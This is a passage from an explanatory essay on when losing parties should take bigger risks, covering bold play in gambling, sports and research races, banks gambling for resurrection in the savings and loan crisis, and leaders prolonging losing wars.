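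With favourable bets, a smaller minimum stake is even better. If the gambler with a 55 percent chance of winning each bet could bet half-units, her chance of success would rise from 65 to 87 percent, and with small enough bets it would approach certainty.

Bold play is one of the optimal strategies for unfavourable bets, but there are others. A gambler who has 7 units and wants 20 can stake 3 to try to reach 10, instead of staking all 7, and have the same chance of reaching 20 if she then continues in the right way. She doesn't have to risk everything at the first opportunity, but she has to avoid a long series of small unfavourable bets.

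### Limits on stakes and moving targets

The theorem also depends on the gambler being able to bet any amount she likes. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972), in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, showed that bold play can be suboptimal when the casino limits bet sizes. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, extended and explained this result.

Suppose the target is 100, the limit is 30 and the gambler has 49. Bold play stakes 30. If she loses, she has 19, and three wins in a row take her only to 38, 68 and 98. If she stakes 29 instead and loses, she has 20, and three wins take her to 40, 70 and exactly 100. When wins are rare enough, needing one fewer win after a loss outweighs whatever she gives up by betting slightly less. It's still best to use few bets, but making the largest permitted bet doesn't always achieve that.

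A target that grows with each bet affects the best strategy less than one might expect. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Primitive Casinos* (Chen, Shepp and colleagues, 2005) describes a man with $20,000 who will be killed at dawn unless he repays $100,000 to a loan shark. His debt grows by a fixed percentage with every bet. This seems to give him even more reason to hurry, and bold play does remain optimal when an unfavourable bet pays even money. It can fail when a win pays more than the stake and the debt grows very fast. If a win pays twice the stake, for example, the known failures involve a debt that grows by more than 50 percent with each bet.

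Schweinsberg mentions Dubins's result that bold play is not always optimal if the chance of winning depends on how much money the gambler has, even when every bet is unfavourable. This is another exception, and it probably matters more outside casinos. A company with more cash may be able to hire better people and improve its odds on the next project, so it could make sense to build up resources before trying the largest bet.

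### Whether time helps or hurts

The gamblers in the table are all equally far behind, starting with 5 units and needing 20. Some should be bold and others patient because another round improves the position of some and worsens that of others on average. A losing side should usually wait if its position improves with time, but if it is being worn down, it should concentrate its risk in a few large bets while it still has enough to stake.

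The same reasoning applies to the length of a contest. Skinner's weaker basketball team makes 50 percent of its two-pointers and its opponent makes 55 percent, so on average it falls slightly further behind with each exchange of possessions. It should therefore want fewer exchanges, which it can get by using the full 24 seconds allowed for each attack instead of its usual 16. If the score is level with 24 minutes left, the bell-curve approximation puts its chance of winning at about 32 percent at the normal pace and 34 percent if it slows down. Slowing down can help even when the team is slightly behind, as long as plenty of time remains. A stronger team that has fallen behind early should want a long game and has little reason to gamble.

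But a favourable trend helps only if there is time for it to work. The timid gambler at 55 percent needs about 79 bets on average to finish. If the casino were closing after two bets, she could reach 20 only by staking 5 and then 10, so she would have to play boldly and accept a 30 percent chance of success. A default-dead company can be in the same position even if its revenue is growing.

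## What the opponent does in reply

In most of the calculations so far, the side that is behind chooses its risk while its opponent carries on as before. Usually the opponent can adjust too, and a side that is ahead wants a predictable result. For example, *Strategic behaviour and risk taking in football* reports that Palomino, Rigotti and Rustichini showed that football teams play more defensively when they are leading than when they are level or behind, especially late in a match. Economists work out where such adjustments end up by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others.

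### When both sides choose their variance

Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, model a race between two players. A single number measures how far ahead player 1 is. The players' choices affect how widely this number varies but not its average direction. Each player continuously earns an income that depends on her position and stays within fixed limits. They prove that there is an equilibrium in which patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

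The reason is easier to see in a related model from Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, in which the gap changes one step at a time. Let p(s) be the current income of a player who is s steps ahead, and let v(s) be the average income she can expect from now on, with the near future counting for more. If the gap is as likely to grow as to shrink, then:

v(s) − ½[v(s − 1) + v(s + 1)] = K[p(s) − v(s)]

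K is a positive number that depends on her patience and on how often the gap changes. The left side measures how much she prefers staying where she is to an even chance of moving one step forward or back. It is positive whenever she earns more now than she can expect to earn on average. A leader (the player ahead) with a large enough lead already earns the maximum. She wants the gap to stay as it is because, in Cabral's words, "things can only get worse". The laggard (the player behind) then earns the minimum and wants the gap to move.

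This argument depends on income having a ceiling and a floor. Without a ceiling, a leader might gain more from extending her lead than she would lose by being caught. The argument also depends on the players being patient, because a very impatient player cares mainly about the next step. If income rises faster and faster as a lead grows, an impatient leader who hasn't reached the ceiling may want to gamble, and Cabral notes that the gap can then tend to shrink.

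Cabral and Anderson also give a condition under which both players take risks when neither is far ahead, so that one of them soon becomes dominant. This can't happen if the players are competing for a fixed total, because anything one player gains from extra variance comes from the other. But a dominant firm may earn more than two evenly matched firms earn together. Both firms could then prefer to break the tie, even though neither knows which will end up ahead.

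In this model, players can take more risk without lowering their average result, and nobody can leave. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) drops both assumptions. Two players pay a running cost to stay in a race for a single prize. The race ends at a random moment, and whoever is ahead then wins. Each player can advance at a steady speed or choose a risky option whose average speed may be higher or lower.

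In the equilibrium of Liu's model, the laggard takes the risky option, however slow it is on average, until he falls so far behind that he quits. The break-even rule, which limits how much average speed he should give up for variance, doesn't apply here because it assumes the safe plan has some chance of winning. The laggard's safe plan has none, because if both players advance steadily, the gap never closes and he spends resources on a race he will lose. Making the gamble worse therefore makes him quit sooner instead of playing safe.

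The leader plays safe if the risky option is slower on average. If it is slightly faster on average, she still plays safe for most of the race but switches to the risky option when the laggard is close to quitting. A little luck would then force him out, so a leader who starts gambling has not necessarily made a mistake.

### Copying and breaking away

Both sides can also change how closely their results move together. Correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 the two results rise and fall in step, at 0 there is no such link, and below 0 one tends to rise when the other falls. If the two sides' scores have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ, then:

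variance of the margin = s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂

Suppose each side's score has a standard deviation of 10 and the laggard expects to finish 10 points behind. With the bell-curve model used earlier, his chance of winning depends heavily on the correlation, even though neither side's own average or variance changes:

| Correlation between the scores | Standard deviation of the margin | Laggard's chance of winning |
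|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 17.3 | 28% |
| 0 | 14.1 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

A leader can therefore protect her lead by copying the laggard, so that luck affects both alike. The laggard has to do something different, even if it makes his expected result much worse. Under the break-even rule, he should accept an expected defeat up to 12 points worse if that brings the correlation down from 0.8 to 0.

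Sailors call this kind of copying "covering". In a match race, which has only two yachts, the leader stays close to its pursuer and turns when the pursuer turns, so a change in the wind helps or hurts both. The best-known failure to do this came in the deciding race of the 1983 America's Cup. Dennis Conner's *Liberty* had a good lead but didn't cover *Australia II*, which found better wind, overtook it and won the Cup.

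It isn't clear that this mistake decided the Cup. In Sports Illustrated's *Why We Lost the America's Cup* (1984), an American insider rejected the criticism of Conner's tactics and pointed out that *Australia II* was the better boat. *Stochastic hybrid differential games and match race problems* (2019) notes that the leading boat can use the turbulence from its sails to control the other boat, so some of the benefit of covering comes from slowing the pursuer rather than from raising the correlation.

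Cabral applies the same idea to research. In his example, two laboratories trying to develop a better superconductor must each choose a type of ceramic to work on. If they choose the same one, it works for both or for neither, so the gap between them can't change. If they choose different ones, their successes are independent.

Suppose one round of research is left and the laggard is a single step behind. Material A works with probability 50 percent and material B with probability 40 percent. If the leader works on A, the laggard can draw level only by working on B, and only if B works and A doesn't, which has a 20 percent chance. But if the leader expects this, she can switch to B too, so neither side should be predictable. In equilibrium, the laggard chooses B, the worse material, 60 percent of the time, and the leader chooses A 60 percent of the time. This gives the laggard a 12 percent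 chance of drawing level.

Cabral proves a similar result for a race without a final round. When one line of research is slightly better than the other and the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard takes the worse line more often than the leader does. He therefore falls further behind on average, although he is doing the best he can. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that he was bad at choosing projects.

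The result doesn't hold when one line is much better than the other. Both players then choose the better line, because in a long race the laggard also has to worry about falling further behind. Cabral assumes that the players choose at the same time, and thinks either side would benefit from seeing the other's choice first. A leader who can't see what the laggard is doing will find it harder to copy.

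Cabral's model also has only two players. He notes that a leading yacht's best strategy is much more complicated when there are more than two boats, and suspects that the same is true of research races. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, by Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), studies contests with any proportion of winners. They find that each contestant should raise the variance of her performance and lower its correlation with the others' when fewer than half can win, and do the opposite when more than half can. With many entrants and one prize, an average contestant will probably lose, so she has reason to gamble before anyone has fallen behind.

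### Two gamblers instead of a casino

A gambler who faces unfavourable odds at a casino should play boldly. *Two-Person Red-and-Black with Bet-Dependent Win Probabilities* (Pontiggia, 2005) replaces the casino with a second gambler, who also chooses how much to stake. The two players hold a fixed amount of money between them, and each wants all of it. In every round, each player stakes at least one unit without seeing the other's choice, and the winner takes the loser's stake.

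In one version, if player 1 stakes a and player 2 stakes b, then:

player 1's chance of winning the round = wa/[wa + (1 − w)b]

The number w is the weight given to player 1's money. When w is one half, the game is fair, and a player who holds 30 percent of the money wins 30 percent of the time, whatever either player does. If w is below one half, the only equilibrium is for player 1 to stake everything in every round and for player 2 to stake one unit.

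The next table shows how much boldness is worth to player 1 when w is 0.4, the players hold 10 units between them and player 2 always stakes one unit:

| Units player 1 holds | Player 1 wins with bold play | Player 1 wins with timid play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 37% | 12% |
| 8 | 72% | 43% |

A player with 8 of the 10 units should still play boldly, because the odds in each round are against her and a long game makes her more likely to lose. Her opponent therefore wants a long game. When each holds 5 units and both stake everything, one round settles the game and he wins 60 percent of the time. If he stakes one unit at a time instead, she has to win five rounds in a row, and his chance rises to 63 percent.

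This result depends on a larger stake improving the odds of winning the round, which is not the case in many contests. A player with 5 units has a 77 percent chance of beating a one-unit stake if she bets all 5, but only a 40 percent chance if she bets one. Pontiggia also considers a game in which the chance of winning a round is fixed. Staking more than one unit then only exposes a player to a larger loss, and it is an equilibrium for both players, including the disadvantaged one, to be timid.

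### Whether people take the risks that equilibrium requires

In *Hold or roll*, Seale, Stein and Rapoport (2014) tested people's choices in what they call jeopardy race games. On her turn, a contestant can "roll", which may move her further ahead but risks a temporary setback, or "hold", which keeps her gains from that turn and lets her rival play.

In the dice game Pig, a player rolls a die as often as she likes and adds up the results, but if she rolls a 1 she loses everything from that turn. The first to 100 wins. Suppose she has made 20 points this turn and will have 95 if she stops. Another roll would gain her nothing on average, since a five-in-six chance of gaining about 4 points balances a one-in-six chance of losing 20. But if her rival has 98 points, he will win on his next roll unless it is a 1. Stopping therefore gives her less than a 17 percent chance of winning, while rolling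 until she reaches 100 gives her about 75 percent.

Seale and colleagues worked out the equilibrium for their games and compared it with how people played in three experiments. The players held too often, but this bias was much smaller when they had to commit in advance to how long they would keep taking the risk.

Something similar happens in the wheel game on *The Price Is Right*, where contestants try to get as close as possible to a dollar in one or two spins without going over. Tenorio and Cason, in *To Spin or Not to Spin?*, compared play on the show and in the laboratory with the game's equilibrium. Contestants often departed from the equilibrium when the decision was difficult, and the size of the stakes made little difference. The pattern fits omission bias, a tendency to mind a loss more when it results from acting than from failing to act.

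The same bias may partly explain why hockey coaches wait too long to pull the goalkeeper. If so, it could help to set the time before the game. But basketball teams that are behind seem to take too much risk by shooting too many threes. Perhaps this is because a three-pointer is an ordinary play, while an extra roll or an empty net is a visible choice to put something at risk.

### What the contest costs onlookers

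In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. The outcome may still be bad for the players as a group, and the definition doesn't cover effects on anyone else.

Abraham (2023), in *A Game of Competition for Risk*, shows how large the cost can be. Two firms each choose their own chance of failing. A bank might do this by offering depositors a higher interest rate, which attracts customers but makes the bank more fragile. A firm that fails pays a penalty P. If both survive, the one that took more risk wins a prize worth 1, and if only one survives, it wins the prize. In equilibrium the firms vary their risk unpredictably, and on average:

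chance that a firm fails = √[(P + 1)² + 1] − (P + 1)

If the penalty is as large as the prize, each firm's expected payoff is about 0.24 of the prize. The firms could have had almost 0.5 each by agreeing to take almost no risk and leaving the prize to chance, so competition loses them more than half of that payoff. It also creates a 42 percent chance that at least one firm fails. If a failure hurts customers or neighbours, they bear that risk without any share in the prize.

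Raising the penalty for failure helps onlookers, because the chance of at least one failure falls from 66 percent when a failing firm loses only the prize to 23 percent when the penalty is three times the prize. But a larger penalty also lowers the firms' own expected payoffs, so they have reason to oppose it. More competitors make things worse for onlookers, even though each firm takes less risk on average. With a penalty equal to the prize, the expected number of failures rises from about 0.5 with two firms towards 1 as the number of firms grows.

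In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) finds that for a broad class of costs, more unequal prizes lead contestants to produce results that are better on average but riskier. He also finds that research rivals reach breakthroughs faster than is best for the rivals themselves. If faster research is more dangerous to other people, the best speed for everyone is even lower.

A leader may keep racing even when this endangers everyone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a leader and a follower who can race past a safety threshold. A leader slightly past the threshold may pause and let the follower catch up, but one far past it keeps racing, possibly forever.

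## Failing banks and other people's money

A hockey team that pulls its goalkeeper when it is behind risks losing by more goals, which hardly matters to anyone. But when the owners of a failing bank gamble for resurrection, they risk money that its depositors would otherwise get back.

### How a bad bet can pay

Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and its assets are worth only 95. If the owners play safe, they get nothing and the depositors are 5 short. The owners don't have to make up the difference, because limited liability means they can't lose more than they put in.

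Now suppose the owners can swap the assets for an investment that has a 30 percent chance of being worth 120 and a 70 percent chance of being worth 70. If it succeeds, they keep 20 after repaying the depositors. If it fails, they get nothing, as they would have anyway.

| | Safe course | Gamble (average result) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the assets | 95 | 85 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 6 |
| Depositors lose | 5 | 21 |

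On average, the gamble loses 10 overall, but the owners gain 6 because the depositors lose 16 more than they would without it. The owners can therefore want the gamble without being reckless or misjudging the odds.

If the assets end up worth A and the bank owes D, then:

owners receive the larger of A − D and 0

depositors lose the larger of D − A and 0

The owners' share works like a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. The owners can keep the assets by paying the depositors 100, and will do so only if the assets are worth more. An option is worth more when results vary more, because its holder benefits from good results and can walk away from bad ones. If the investment had an even chance of ending at 120 or 70, its average value would still be 95, but the owners' share would be worth 10 and the depositors' expected loss would rise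 by the same 10.

This isn't quite a threshold payoff. Every result below 100 is the same to the owners, but above 100 they keep each extra unit. They therefore have less reason to gamble when they have more of their own money in the bank. The next table applies the same gamble, which adds 25 to the assets 30 percent of the time and removes 25 otherwise, to banks that all owe 100:

| Assets at the start | Owners receive if they play safe | Owners receive on average if they gamble | Depositors' expected loss if owners play safe | Depositors' expected loss if owners gamble |
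|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 1.5 | 20 | 31.5 |
| 95 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 21 |
| 105 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| 115 | 15 | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| 125 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The owners want the gamble even when the bank has assets of 105 and can still pay everyone it owes. They turn it down only when their own stake is about 11 or more. This is one argument for capital requirements, which make owners keep a minimum amount of their own money at risk.

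### Why depositors don't object

Lenders who could lose money have good reason to prevent such gambles. They can charge more interest, write restrictions into the loan contract or refuse to lend, and uninsured depositors can withdraw their money. Insured depositors have little reason to do any of this, because the insurer will repay them if the bank fails.

*How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) credits the economist Robert Merton with showing in 1977 that deposit insurance amounts to a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price. If a bank has assets worth 70 and debts of 100, its owners can in effect hand the assets to the insurer and have it settle the debts. This right is worth more when the bank's results vary more. Unless the insurer charges riskier banks higher premiums, deposit insurance therefore creates moral hazard,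 an incentive to take more risk because somebody else bears part of the losses.

Insurance also makes it easier to enlarge the bet. Suppose the bank with assets of 95 takes in another 100 of insured deposits and doubles the gamble, so that it gains or loses 50. The owners' expected payoff rises from 6 to 13.5, while the insurer's expected loss rises from 21 to 38.5. The owners' expected payoff more than doubles because the original gap of 5 does not double. They can even offer depositors unusually high interest, since they bear the extra cost only if the gamble succeeds.

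### The savings and loan crisis

The standard case is the crisis among American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in the 1980s. Thrifts took in savings deposits and made long-term home loans, mostly at fixed interest rates. When rates rose sharply around 1980, they had to pay depositors more while their old loans earned the same.

By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion of assets were insolvent, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the thrifts' insurer, which was separate from the banks' insurer, had only $6.3 billion.

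Regulators kept the thrifts open and waited for interest rates to fall. They lowered capital requirements and loosened accounting rules, while Congress and several states let thrifts make riskier investments. Congress had also raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account in 1980. Rates did fall in 1983, which made many traditional thrifts profitable again, but others remained insolvent and were free to grow:

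| End of year | Insolvent thrifts | Their total assets | Insurer's reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 43 | $0.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 1982 | 415 | $220 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 1984 | 695 | $360 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 1986 | 672 | $343 billion | −$6.3 billion |
| 1988 | 508 | $297 billion | −$75 billion |

Between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, total thrift assets grew by 56 percent, more than twice as fast as assets at commercial and savings banks. Thrift assets in Texas grew by 117 percent. Empire Savings and Loan, near Dallas, grew from about $13 million in assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983, and failed in March 1984. American Diversified in California grew from $11 million to $978 million in three years.

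Much of the new money went into property development. To attract it, Empire and other Texas thrifts paid about one percentage point more than commercial banks on certificates of deposit. Research cited by the FDIC found that thrifts with less capital paid more even on fully insured deposits. Insured depositors needed no compensation for risk, so this fits the theory that owners with nothing to lose were bidding for money to gamble with. At the height of the crisis, competition for deposits forced even well-capitalised banks in Texas to pay about half a percentage point extra.

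*The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut, 2000) puts the final cost at $152.9 billion, far more than $25 billion. Taxpayers bore $123.8 billion of it. The insurer and its successor closed or otherwise dealt with 1,043 thrifts between 1986 and 1995.

Delay caused only part of the increase. Nearly 500 new thrifts opened between 1980 and 1986, so some of the later losses came from institutions that regulators couldn't have closed in early 1983. Property prices also collapsed in several regions, and in 1986 Congress withdrew tax breaks that had encouraged commercial building. But delay gave insolvent thrifts several more years to borrow with a government guarantee, and it left the insurer less and less able to close them.

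### Gambling and looting

Some thrift owners could profit more simply by taking money out of the thrift than by gambling with it. In *Looting*, Akerlof and Romer (1993) distinguish owners who "go for broke", hoping a risky investment will succeed, from owners who "go broke" on purpose after taking out as much money as they can.

Their basic rule compares the true value of the owners' stake, V, with the most the owners can pay themselves, M. If M is smaller than V, they do best by running the business well. If M is larger, they do best by taking M and letting the business default, even if it was solvent to begin with. Once they decide to do this, they have no reason to care about the business's future earnings, which will go to the creditors.

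In the earlier example, suppose lax accounting lets the owners of the bank with assets of 95 pay themselves 10 before it fails. Without adding any variance, they get a certain 10, which is better than a gamble worth 6 on average, and the depositors' loss rises from 5 to 15.

Akerlof and Romer think looting explains the behavior of many thrifts better than gambling does. An owner who was gambling that his loans would succeed would still check who the borrowers were, but many thrifts kept poor records or didn't make borrowers fill in applications. Such loans could still be useful to a looter. A thrift might lend a developer $1 million for two years and add $280,000 to the loan to cover interest and fees. It could then pay itself the interest and fees out of the loan and report them as income, although the developer had paid nothing. The reported profits helped justify dividends and high salaries.

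Other owners took money out through deals with related companies. In 1988, the Southmark Corporation transferred a group of companies to a thrift it owned in exchange for property of similar value. An investment bank had valued the companies at $140.6 million, but by 1990 it was clear that they were worth less than nothing.

Careless lending can also come from incompetence. The FDIC reports that most thrifts were not full of fraud, but few had the expertise for their new kinds of lending. The crisis therefore shows how much damage insolvent institutions can do with insured deposits, but not how much of that damage came from gambling.

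### What distressed banks usually do

Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on a much larger group, using quarterly reports from US commercial banks, excluding thrifts, for 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. The data cover 15,915 banks in the earlier period and 8,131 in the later one. Each period includes a banking crisis, and regulation was much stricter in the later one.

They counted a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth for its period on two measures. One was its equity ratio, which is the owners' equity divided by the bank's assets. The other was its Z-score:

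Z-score = (return on assets + equity ratio) / standard deviation of return on assets

This measures how many standard deviations earnings would have to fall to use up the bank's equity. About 4 percent of the observations in the earlier period and 3 percent in the later one met both conditions. These banks were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to fail within three years than similar banks, while the average chance of failure for all banks was about 2 percent.

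On average, these banks borrowed less, cut dividends and moved into safer assets, which is the opposite of what they should have done if they were gambling. Over the next year, they raised their equity ratios by about 0.8 percentage points relative to other banks, even though losses were using up about 7 percent of their equity every quarter. Their ratios had started at an average of 4.3 percent in the earlier period and 5.7 percent in the later one.

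Distressed banks rebuilt their capital partly by shrinking. In 1985–1994, they cut their assets by about 8 percent, deposits by 9 percent and staff by 7 percent compared with other banks. They also issued new shares, cut dividends by about a quarter and paid slightly lower interest on deposits. They behaved similarly in 2005–2014, but rebuilt capital more slowly during the financial crisis, when those without government support raised their equity ratios by only about 0.3 points.

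Measures of risk improved too. Z-scores rose and earnings became less volatile in both periods. Loans to the banks' own executives, which might have been used to hide risk or take money out, also declined.

The cuts in assets, deposits and dividends are better evidence of caution than the changes in Z-scores. A bank that qualifies as distressed partly because its earnings have been erratic will often have steadier earnings the next year, even if it changes nothing. Ben-David and colleagues ran extra checks for this kind of rebound in their balance-sheet results, and the pattern remained.

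Another possible problem is that the main results include only banks that survived for a year, so they may leave out banks that gambled and failed. But the results were similar over a single quarter, and banks that later failed had also been cutting their assets and staff. One exception was that in 1985–1994, distressed banks that went on to fail paid higher deposit rates than those that survived, as gamblers might.

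These findings don't overturn the usual account of the thrift crisis, because the average distressed bank in the study still had some equity, while hundreds of thrifts had none. Ben-David and colleagues also measured only the net change in risk, so moral hazard may still have made banks cut risk by less than they otherwise would have. An earlier version, *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019), stated that none of the results fitted a gambling strategy. The 2020 version is more cautious and describes it as likely that some distressed banks do take more risk.

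Other research they review is mixed. One study found that US banks whose share prices had slumped chose riskier assets. Another found that Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their owners and other large borrowers after the financial turmoil of August 2007. But insurers that suffered heavy losses in the financial crisis reduced their risk. About a third of Italian banks with large drops in profitability recovered, mainly those that cut lending to their riskiest borrowers.

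### When the incentive leads to gambling

Ben-David and colleagues suggest several reasons why most distressed banks don't gamble: they have valuable future business to protect, their managers worry about their careers, depositors might run, and supervisors can intervene. Gambling should be more common where these restraints are weak.

A bank's franchise value is the value of its future business, which the owners usually lose if the bank fails. If it is worth 10 to the owners of the bank with assets of 105, playing safe is worth 15 to them and gambling 12, whereas without it the figures were 5 and 9. Varraso (2025) builds the motive to protect franchise value into a detailed model of banking, in which banks with little net worth relative to their risky assets take on less interest-rate risk, despite deposit insurance.

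But franchise value can also make gambling more attractive. If supervisors are certain to close the bank with assets of 95, its owners can keep the future business only by gambling successfully, which raises the value of the gamble from 6 to 9. Supervisors therefore need to act while the owners still have something to protect, and to stop a bank from taking new risks once they have decided to close it.

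Managers often have more to lose than shareholders when a bank fails, because they can lose their jobs and reputations, while shareholders can spread their money over many companies. Akerlof and Romer note that managers at thrifts with many small shareholders often wanted to protect their jobs and reputations, and that the worst abuses tended to occur where one owner had control. But a manager who expects to be fired anyway may prefer to gamble, as may a political leader who expects to lose power after a defeat. Ownership doesn't seem to explain much among commercial banks, since Ben-David and colleagues found little difference between publicly traded and private ones.

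The threat of a run restrains a bank only if depositors can see that it is in trouble. When interest rates rose in 2022, the market value of banks' long-term assets fell. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (Granja, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that banks moved nearly $1 trillion of securities into an accounting category that kept such losses off their balance sheets. The banks most exposed to a run were the most likely to do this. Over 10 percent of banks that got more than half their funding from uninsured deposits did so, compared with only 1 percent of those that got less than a fifth.

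Riskier banks also reduced their protection against further rate rises. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, had hedges covering about 12 percent of its securities at the end of 2021 but only 0.4 percent a year later. Selling hedges that had gained value brought an immediate profit but left the bank more exposed if rates kept rising. Granja and colleagues suggest that some weak banks were gambling for resurrection, though they present this as speculation. Silicon Valley Bank might also have sincerely expected rates to fall.

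Weak supervision makes it easier for banks to hide losses and to gamble. Earlier research had found that state supervisors were more lenient than national ones, and Granja and colleagues found that banks with both were more likely to reclassify their securities. Matvos, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary Tightening, Commercial Real Estate Distress, and US Bank Fragility*, found that banks with a higher risk of insolvency and lenient state oversight were especially likely to hide losses by "extend-and-pretend", giving struggling borrowers more time so that their loans don't count as bad.

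Stricter rules seem to make distressed banks more cautious, but they don't explain all of the caution. After Congress required regulators in 1991 to intervene earlier, distressed commercial banks increased their equity ratios by over 50 percent more than before. But these banks had already been cutting their risk before then, and the improvement didn't persist in 2005–2014.

Rising interest rates hurt both savings banks and thrifts in the early 1980s, but savings bank failures cost far less, according to the FDIC, which supervised the savings banks. The FDIC had enough money to close failing savings banks, and it restricted the growth of others. Most of these savings banks also had no shareholders who could profit from a gamble, whereas by 1986 thrifts with shareholders held 64 percent of their industry's assets. The comparison can't separate the effect of supervision from that of ownership.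 Still, the thrift crisis combined owners who stood to gain from gambling, a steady supply of insured deposits and an insurer that couldn't afford to stop them.

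## Leaders who fight on in losing wars

A political leader can end up in much the same position as the owners of a failing bank, even without limited liability. Once a war has gone badly enough for the leader to lose power, further defeats may do the leader little more harm, while soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences.

### Why citizens punish defeat

Suppose a government can end a losing war now by giving up territory worth 20. If it fights on, it has a one in five chance of gaining 10 and a four in five chance of losing 50. Fighting on loses the country 38 on average, nearly twice as much as settling. But if citizens remove any leader who loses a war, a leader who settles is certain to be removed, while one who fights on has a one in five chance of staying in power.

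Citizens could avoid this by keeping leaders who settle, but Downs and Rocke (1994) explain in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* why citizens might not want to. A leader knows far more about a foreign conflict than the public does. When a war goes badly, citizens can't tell whether the decision to fight was reckless or sensible but unlucky, so they have to judge the leader by the result. They will therefore sometimes dismiss a leader who made the best possible decision.

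If citizens excused every defeat, a leader keener on war than they were could start one and blame bad luck for losing it. The threat of removal from office after a defeat discourages this, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to continue a war that citizens would end if they knew what the leader knew.

### Gambling when nobody is misinformed

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that leaders can have the same incentive even when citizens are fully informed. In their model, two countries are in a dispute, and the outcome for one of them is a number x between 0 (total defeat) and 1 (total victory). Its leader cares only about staying in office, which requires support from more than half of a group of n people. Each of them supports her with probability s, which rises steadily with x. By the bell-curve approximation:

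chance of staying in office ≈ Φ[2√n(s − ½)]

Goemans and Fey leave out the 2, which makes the curve less steep but doesn't affect their argument. The leader's chance rises sharply when about half the group supports her and is nearly flat elsewhere. Her payoff is therefore close to a step function, even though her citizens care about every bit of x.

The next table sets n to 100 and s equal to x. It lets the leader choose any gamble that leaves the average outcome unchanged:

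| Expected outcome | Chance of staying in office if she accepts it | Chance with the best gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Almost 0% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 82% |
| 0.55 | 84% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 98% | No gamble helps |

Whenever a gamble helps the leader, the best one leads either to total defeat or to an outcome of about 0.59, which is just good enough to make her fairly safe. Aiming for total victory would be a mistake, because a gamble with the same average outcome would succeed less often.

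A leader who expects a share of 0.4 takes a gamble with about a one in three chance of total defeat. She would still prefer to gamble if that chance were 97 percent, because settling for 0.4 gives her only a 2 percent chance of staying in power. Holding the average share fixed is therefore a simplification, since she would give up almost all of her country's expected share to gamble.

Real leaders can't choose from every imaginable gamble, as Goemans and Fey acknowledge. But they can strip one front of troops to attack on another, try a new weapon, or start a limited war that might spread.

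Citizens would be better off if they could promise not to punish a leader who starts from a weak position. But the promise isn't credible, because after a bad result they have no reason to keep her in office. Better public information about how a war is going might therefore reduce the gambling that Downs and Rocke describe, but it wouldn't help in Goemans and Fey's model, where citizens already have that information.

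The model also predicts when the winning side will prevent a gamble by offering better terms. Suppose the winning leader needs half of what is in dispute to stay in office. If the losing leader needs 40 percent, a settlement can satisfy both, so the winner makes an offer that the loser accepts. If the losing leader needs 60 percent, no settlement can satisfy both, and the winner prefers to let him gamble. Losing leaders should therefore gamble most when their supporters demand a lot from the war. However, only one side can make offers in the model, and if that side is losing, it gambles whatever the winning leader needs.

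### Germany's submarine campaign

Goemans and Fey apply their model to Germany's January 1917 decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sank merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning.

By the end of 1916, Germany's leaders expected to lose a long war. Erich Ludendorff, who ran the army with Paul von Hindenburg, later wrote that defeat had "seemed inevitable" if the war lasted. Britain's leaders were confident of winning eventually.

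A compromise peace might have spared Germany a worse defeat, but its leaders didn't think it would save them. They had refused to share power with the growing working class and hoped instead to reward the population with annexed land and money from defeated enemies. Generals, industrialists and intellectuals warned of an "insufficient peace" that would bring people only higher taxes, and many argued it would bring down the monarchy. British leaders also had to reward workers for their sacrifices, but they were willing to extend the vote, which they did in 1918, so they depended less on what they won in the war.

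In December 1916, US President Woodrow Wilson asked both sides to state their peace terms. The new British prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded full reparation and guarantees against Prussian militarism. British leaders knew that Germany would find these terms unacceptable and might respond with submarine attacks, but they preferred that risk to offering terms Germany could accept.

The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the submarine campaign, which he called an all-or-nothing gamble. The main danger was that it would bring the United States into the war, as Germany's ambassador in Washington repeatedly warned. The military leaders expected this too. After they met on 8 January, Hindenburg summed up: "We count upon war with America and have taken all precautions."

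The navy hoped to weaken Britain enough to force it to negotiate before American help could arrive. When Bethmann Hollweg asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the Admiralty asked him what he expected to happen by autumn if Germany didn't use its submarines. Ludendorff didn't expect the campaign to defeat Britain outright, but he hoped that a shortage of shipping would make it ready for "a sensible peace". The campaign resembles the best gamble in the model, which risks total defeat for a result that is only good enough.

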